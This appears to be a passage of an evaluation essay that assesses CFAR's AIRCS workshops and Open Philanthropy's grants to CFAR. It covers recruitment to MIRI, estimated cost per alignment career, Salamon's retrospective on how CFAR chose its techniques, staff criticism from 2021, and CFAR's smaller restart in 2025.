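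Milchior took an online quiz, had two hour-long interviews and completed a two-day programming task, for which MIRI paid him well. MIRI also wanted to meet him at an AIRCS workshop before deciding. He enjoyed much of the workshop, but found it hard to be a participant and a candidate at the same time. In an exercise called circling, members of a group try to put their current feelings into words, and he felt he had to be as honest as possible in front of people who might be assessing him. In CFAR's classes, he was asked to work on a personal problem. His biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the staff helping him with it might have a say in whether he got one. He also had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop before he knew the result of his application.

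Someone from MIRI told him to think of the workshop as a place to meet people rather than an interview. Half a week after it ended, the recruiter wrote that MIRI did not want to go ahead with him for the time being.

The recruiter replied publicly and confirmed that the workshop had settled the matter. Beforehand, he had thought that Milchior probably knew too little about AI safety to suit MIRI straight away, but was a good enough programmer to be worth the risk. He agreed that the double role was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. He said he tried to be open with applicants and believed he usually warned them about this. Milchior accepted that he might have forgotten a warning, but said it would have helped to know about the recruiter's doubts in advance.

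Salamon replied that recruiting for MIRI was only part of the purpose of AIRCS and that she hoped participants would go on to a range of careers in AI safety. She thought the complaint made sense. She wrote that the organisers kept making small changes in response to feedback and that she wondered whether they would find a better format in time.

This is one person's account, and Milchior thought that his rejection had probably affected it. The recruiter disputed several remarks that Milchior attributed to people at the workshop, and Milchior conceded that he had misunderstood some of them. One commenter thought the situation had bothered him more than it would bother most people. But nobody disputed that the workshop had decided his application, and his case was not unusual, since MIRI (2019) wrote that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS.

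The double role also makes the workshops harder to evaluate. MIRI reported that participants loved them, but anyone hoping for a job at MIRI had a reason to sound enthusiastic.

### Twelve graduates

CFAR reported that 12 AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research by the end of 2019. It believed the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of these cases. MIRI had hired six graduates, and others had gone to FHI, OpenAI's alignment team and the research organisation Ought. Three of the 12 had since left their positions (two internships and one full-time job) and were no longer working as alignment researchers.

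The workshops may deserve some credit for six to nine of the people who were working in technical safety research at the end of 2019. The exact number depends on how many of the three who left the field were among the nine whom AIRCS had influenced.

MIRI counted eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019. At 15 participants each, that makes about 240 places, and 12 graduates are 5 per cent of that. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of that programme's participants plausibly become safety researchers. AI Safety Camp puts people into research teams for several weeks, so a similar rate from a four-day workshop would be respectable. But the two rates are only roughly comparable, because the camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and the AIRCS figure includes internships.

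The AIRCS rate probably understates how many participants would eventually enter the field. People who attended in late 2019 had had almost no time to change jobs, and CFAR said the effects of similar programmes had often taken a couple of years to appear. The rate also leaves out anyone who went into AI policy or came to think more clearly about AI risk.

This figure may, however, overstate the workshops' effect. Milchior had applied to MIRI before being invited to AIRCS. If MIRI had hired him, he would have counted as a graduate who went into safety research, although the workshop would have been mainly the last stage of his application. He also met a participant who was already doing a doctorate related to AI safety. CFAR tried to allow for such cases in its count of nine, but it relied on its own judgement, and a "non-trivial" role can be much less than a decisive one.

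Six hires were still a lot for MIRI, whose research team grew by eight over the same two years. But hiring was slower than MIRI had hoped. In its review of 2018, MIRI said that one participant from that year had joined full-time, four had taken internships and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. By the end of 2019 it had hired only six graduates in all, so at most about half of those ten could have joined by then.

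Some respondents to the foundation's own survey named AIRCS or MSFP among the greatest influences on them, so the survey might have provided a more independent check. But Open Philanthropy split the credit for these programmes equally between MIRI and CFAR and did not publish separate results for AIRCS. Rose also thought that most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, so it would have covered only the first year of the workshops.

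## What the money achieved: career data and retrospectives

According to its *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019), CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five organisations in December 2019 and found that 38 of them (58 per cent) had attended a workshop of some kind. CFAR believed that workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of those careers. These figures are the closest CFAR came in public to providing the career evidence that the foundation had asked for.

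The five organisations were MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Such a count requires listing everyone who does this work, checking the names against attendance records, and judging whether a workshop made a difference in each case. The first two steps are fairly easy, although CFAR admitted that the category of alignment researchers is fuzzy. The third is hard, and CFAR thought that neither its staff nor the participants were good at guessing what would have happened without the workshop.

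The figure of 38 is weak evidence that the workshops had any effect. Many researchers may have attended because they already worked on alignment or were about to. MIRI helped run some of the workshops, and CFAR held one at FHI for members of a new research programme there. Attendance among researchers at those two organisations could therefore have been high even if no workshop changed anyone's plans.

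### The 2017 impact report

CFAR had explained its methods more fully two years earlier, in its impact report (CFAR 2017). It surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and again, with an updated survey, in June 2017. Staff read the answers and judged whether each person's current path was high-impact, whether it was much better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Of 894 alumni, 159 (18 per cent) met all three conditions.

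The bar was fairly low, since a $5,000 donation to effective charities could be enough, and 32 of the 159 qualified mainly as donors. Another 13 qualified because they had worked with CFAR or its youth programmes, which makes the measure partly circular. Fifteen had worked or collaborated with MIRI, and 28 had taken steps towards technical AI safety but had no job or track record in it yet. But roughly half the alumni never answered the survey, so CFAR probably missed some who would have qualified.

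The interviews that followed are more informative. CFAR approached 29 of its highest-impact alumni and profiled 22, leaving out five whose paths it did not seem to have affected much. Interviewers asked what the "counterfactual you", who had never encountered CFAR, would be doing now. This was a clever question because someone who wants to be agreeable will tend to answer that they would be doing valuable things anyway, whereas they would tend to say yes if asked whether CFAR had made a difference. CFAR judged that 13 of the 22 had gained at least as much expected impact as an EA organisation gets from a new hire.

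Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety. All twelve knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and eight were already making it a major focus. The workshops therefore seem to have done more to help interested people commit than to introduce anyone to AI risk. In CFAR's published example, a researcher had collaborated with MIRI while studying in Vienna but could not face leaving a doctoral programme to work there. After a workshop in July 2013, a conversation with a staff member helped her work out what bothered her about leaving, and she found ways around it and took the job. It is believable that CFAR influenced her decision, but MIRI already wanted to hire her.

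CFAR also found that its special programmes on AI increased impact per participant about 3.3 times as much as its mainline workshops did. Much of the gap could come from selection, and CFAR acknowledged this kind of problem. It also pointed out that its interviews would miss anyone who would have done more good without CFAR.

### The foundation's own survey

Open Philanthropy's late 2020 survey is a better check, because CFAR did not choose the respondents or interpret their answers. Open Philanthropy reports that it invited 242 people and 217 responded. It paid respondents $200 each for a survey that probably took about three hours.

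Respondents first named the four things in their lives that had most increased their expected impact. Fewer than 16, or under 8 per cent, named CFAR. It still ranked fourth in the unweighted ranking because the answers varied so much, with people naming things such as particular conversations or their mothers. Respondents then rated 34 influences connected with EA. The foundation gave more weight to respondents whose careers it considered more valuable. CFAR did as well as the leading organisations on some of the resulting measures but much worse on others. Rose put it in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong.

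This is a respectable result, but the rankings do not adjust for what each organisation cost. They also depend on splitting credit for joint programmes equally with MIRI, as Salamon had recommended. Respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for groups associated with rationality than for others. Open Philanthropy noted exceptions to this pattern and did not publish CFAR's own score. The survey would not have included people whom CFAR had put off entirely.

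### What a career cost

Open Philanthropy gave CFAR about $2 million in general support for 2016–2019. Divided among 15 careers, that is about $133,000 each. When the foundation asked its advisers whom to survey, it wanted people they would keep in the field even if it meant giving up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation. By that standard, even a career that only just qualified would have been worth more than it cost, though this calculation is rough and depends heavily on its assumptions.

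But this credits the foundation with far too much. Some of the 15 researchers probably attended before the first grant, since CFAR had been running workshops since 2012 and MIRI had hired people from the 2015 summer programme. CFAR did not publish the dates, so we can suppose that five attended before the grant. The foundation also provided only about a third of CFAR's income in 2018 and 2019, excluding money for the venue, so other funders deserve some of the credit.

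CFAR's contribution to each career also has to be estimated. In CFAR's *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR’s Impact on Existential Risk*, one researcher thought she would probably have joined MIRI eventually without CFAR, but gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that she would not have. The last row of the table uses the middle of that range.

| Assumption added at each step | Careers credited to the foundation | Cost per career |
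| --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 careers are due to its grants | 15 | $133,000 |
| Five of the researchers attended before the grants | 10 | $200,000 |
| Other funders earn two-thirds of the credit | 3.3 | $600,000 |
| Each career had a 30 per cent chance of depending on CFAR | 1 | $2,000,000 |

The cost rises to $6 million with her lowest figure and falls to $1.2 million with her highest. At these costs, the grants were worthwhile only if the recruits were much better than the foundation's minimum. That is possible, since its advisers thought a few careers in the survey were worth many times as much as most of the others.

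The true cost may also have been lower. CFAR's count was "at least 15", and it included only people working at five organisations in 2019. One CFAR staff member guessed that about half of its impact was unrelated to career changes, which would halve the cost of doing the same amount of good. He admitted that the evidence for this half was harder to show to others.

### Dependence on MIRI

Any such figure also depends on what the researchers went on to do. CFAR thought its impact had "disproportionately benefited MIRI's research programs", and told donors who saw little value in MIRI's work to lower their estimate of CFAR. In a 2021 online discussion, someone guessed that CFAR was about 60 per cent a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the past few years but no longer was.

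At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the mostly secret research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and it now argues for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

The AIRCS graduates whom MIRI hired in 2018 and 2019 joined shortly before it gave up on its main line of research. This weakens the case for the grants, because the careers CFAR could most easily claim credit for were largely at MIRI. The graduates' work could still have been useful, since someone may have had to try the approach to find out that it failed, and researchers can apply what they learned elsewhere.

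### Why CFAR kept the techniques it did

Salamon came to think that looking for recruits had also damaged the teaching. In *Comment reply* (Salamon, 2022), a post she described as guesswork, she tried to explain why CFAR had not made more progress in developing methods that help people with hard problems such as AI risk.

CFAR's staff kept a class if it convinced them, if participants liked it, and if it seemed to change participants in ways the staff approved of. They paid much less attention to whether it helped anyone solve a problem outside the workshop. Salamon had hoped concern about AI risk would correct for this, because someone who badly wants to solve a problem has good reason to want methods that work. But it can take years to learn whether a technique has improved anyone's research, while staff could see within days whether it had made people keener on a career in AI safety. She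 believes this quicker feedback shaped what she taught, even though she was trying to improve people's reasoning, not persuade them.

Salamon's main example is "internal double crux", which she developed partly from the way mathematicians read textbooks. A reader may accept that a proof is sound without seeing why the theorem must be true, and go back and forth until it seems obvious. She turned this into a 90-minute exercise in which people argued with themselves about whether AI risk was real, so that their gut expectations and explicit reasoning could correct each other. She gave it a prominent place at AIRCS and at MIRI's summer programme, largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously.

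She later suspected that it often helped people talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. One man who had burnt out working on AI safety did the exercise with her, happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out, and went back to the work. He burnt out again about a year later, but a survey of careers taken before then might well have counted him as a success.

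Salamon also wanted AIRCS to look impressive. MIRI could not describe its secret research to potential recruits, so she hoped they would judge it by how well its people seemed to think. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about views of hers that seemed likely to look foolish or went against MIRI's. She chose classes partly for the impression they would make. At the time she saw this as showing participants true evidence, but she now believes it got in the way of real conversation.

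Her account of her own motives is credible because it reflects badly on her. The evidence about participants is much weaker. She mentions several stories like that of the man who burnt out, but nobody compared the research of people who had done the exercise with that of people who had not. She also describes exceptions, such as Focusing, the philosopher Eugene Gendlin's technique for putting a vague sense of unease into words, which gained standing at CFAR partly because it had helped with actual research.

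Her argument also raises a problem with how the foundation judged CFAR, although she doesn't blame the foundation. From 2018, Open Philanthropy relied mainly on career changes, the same signal she thinks distorted the curriculum. An organisation that became more persuasive would have done better by that measure, whether or not anyone was thinking more clearly.

### Replies and a list of successes

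Several readers thought Salamon was too harsh. One, who knew CFAR's European workshops, replied that it "actually got quite far", and praised its teaching and how much it had learned for such a small organisation. He partly blamed its surroundings, since AI safety offers even less feedback than rationality training. A former staff member argued that the task was so ambitious that CFAR was very likely to fail in some way, and that the training might take ten years to show results.

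Another commenter had hoped that CFAR would invent tests of rationality that were hard to game, which would have given it a measure of success other than careers. The reply was that many people had briefly looked at the idea, found it hard and moved on to something more promising.

Salamon agreed that CFAR had done some real good, though the benefits she listed did not include careers in AI safety, the foundation's main reason for funding it. She thought CFAR had learned to run workshops that made people more aware and more able to choose, for about four days and to a lesser degree for months afterwards. It had also introduced people who were glad to have met, and taught several useful techniques, including double crux and the inner simulator. It had probably helped EA keep caring about true beliefs as many newcomers joined, though she wasn't sure of the direction of that effect.

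### The criticism of 2021

Some of the criticism was about how CFAR and MIRI treated people. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* in October 2021 (Taylor, 2021). She appears to be the researcher in CFAR's case study who put the chance at 10 to 50 per cent. If so, someone CFAR presented as an early success left MIRI after about two years.

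Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive once its leaders came to expect powerful AI soon, and that it told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. She said that executives discouraged her from revealing anything that would harm the reputation of MIRI or CFAR, and that she was afraid to criticise either. She found it harder to hold CFAR responsible than she would a more closed group, because CFAR had no clear boundary between insiders and outsiders. She also wrote that she did some of her best research while at MIRI, and that ordinary companies often harm their employees too. Her most specific complaints are about MIRI, where she worked, so they are not direct evidence about CFAR's workshops.

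Salamon replied in the discussion that nobody had embezzled money, and guessed that CFAR was less corrupt than most American nonprofits of its size and age. But she admitted that she had told different staff members different stories about how their work would help save the world, depending on what motivated them, and had withheld information to keep control of CFAR's plans. She thought this had wasted good people's time and money. Others defended CFAR more firmly. Someone with first-hand experience of the organisation responded to another commenter's much harsher description of life there, saying that several of the claims were false and that others distorted real events.

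In 2019, CFAR wrote that morale and trust among its staff had improved over two years, but that five of the 13 long-term employees who had left did so at least partly because of burnout.

### Pause and restart

CFAR largely stopped running workshops in 2020. The pandemic and the loss of the foundation's support may both have contributed, but Salamon emphasises that she changed her mind about her work. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* describes the next five years as hibernation, during which outsiders could not easily tell whether CFAR still existed. When *What is Going On With CFAR?* (niplav, 2022) asked whether it was defunct, Salamon answered that it was not and that she was at a small experimental workshop that day. By then, all its core staff worked part-time. That autumn, CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic.

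In late 2025 CFAR published a series of posts that it said explained what it had changed its mind about (CFAR, 2025). According to one of them, *What's going on at CFAR?*, the total of about 1,900 guests counts people once for each programme they attended. CFAR ran about sixty retreats between 2012 and 2020, so the total works out at roughly 32 guests per retreat, which fits the group sizes it reported at the time.

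Salamon wrote that she could no longer run the old workshops herself. She had been frightened about AI risk all the time, and had paid most attention to participants who might do good work on AI safety, give money or spread CFAR's ideas. She had also claimed more authority than she now thinks she deserved. CFAR no longer tries to recruit people for AI safety or asks for money on the grounds that it will help with AI risk. She plans to close CFAR if it can't support itself this way.

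CFAR held the first of its new mainline workshops in November 2025. About two-thirds of the material was familiar, and Salamon thought the instructors were more relaxed and the participants under less pressure than before. Sabien, who no longer worked at CFAR, advised people not to go. He wrote that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first, although he thought this had caused no problem for at least 95 per cent of participants. He did not want to give details, and another commenter objected that this left CFAR with nothing specific to answer.

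CFAR is now much smaller. In December 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months. That implies it was spending roughly $32,000 a month, compared with the $115,000 a month it had planned for 2020. The November workshop lost about $28,400. CFAR hoped to raise at least $125,000 and to run about four workshops in 2026. It later reported on the funding site Manifund that it had fallen short of its fundraising goal, and listed one workshop in January 2026 and the next in September.
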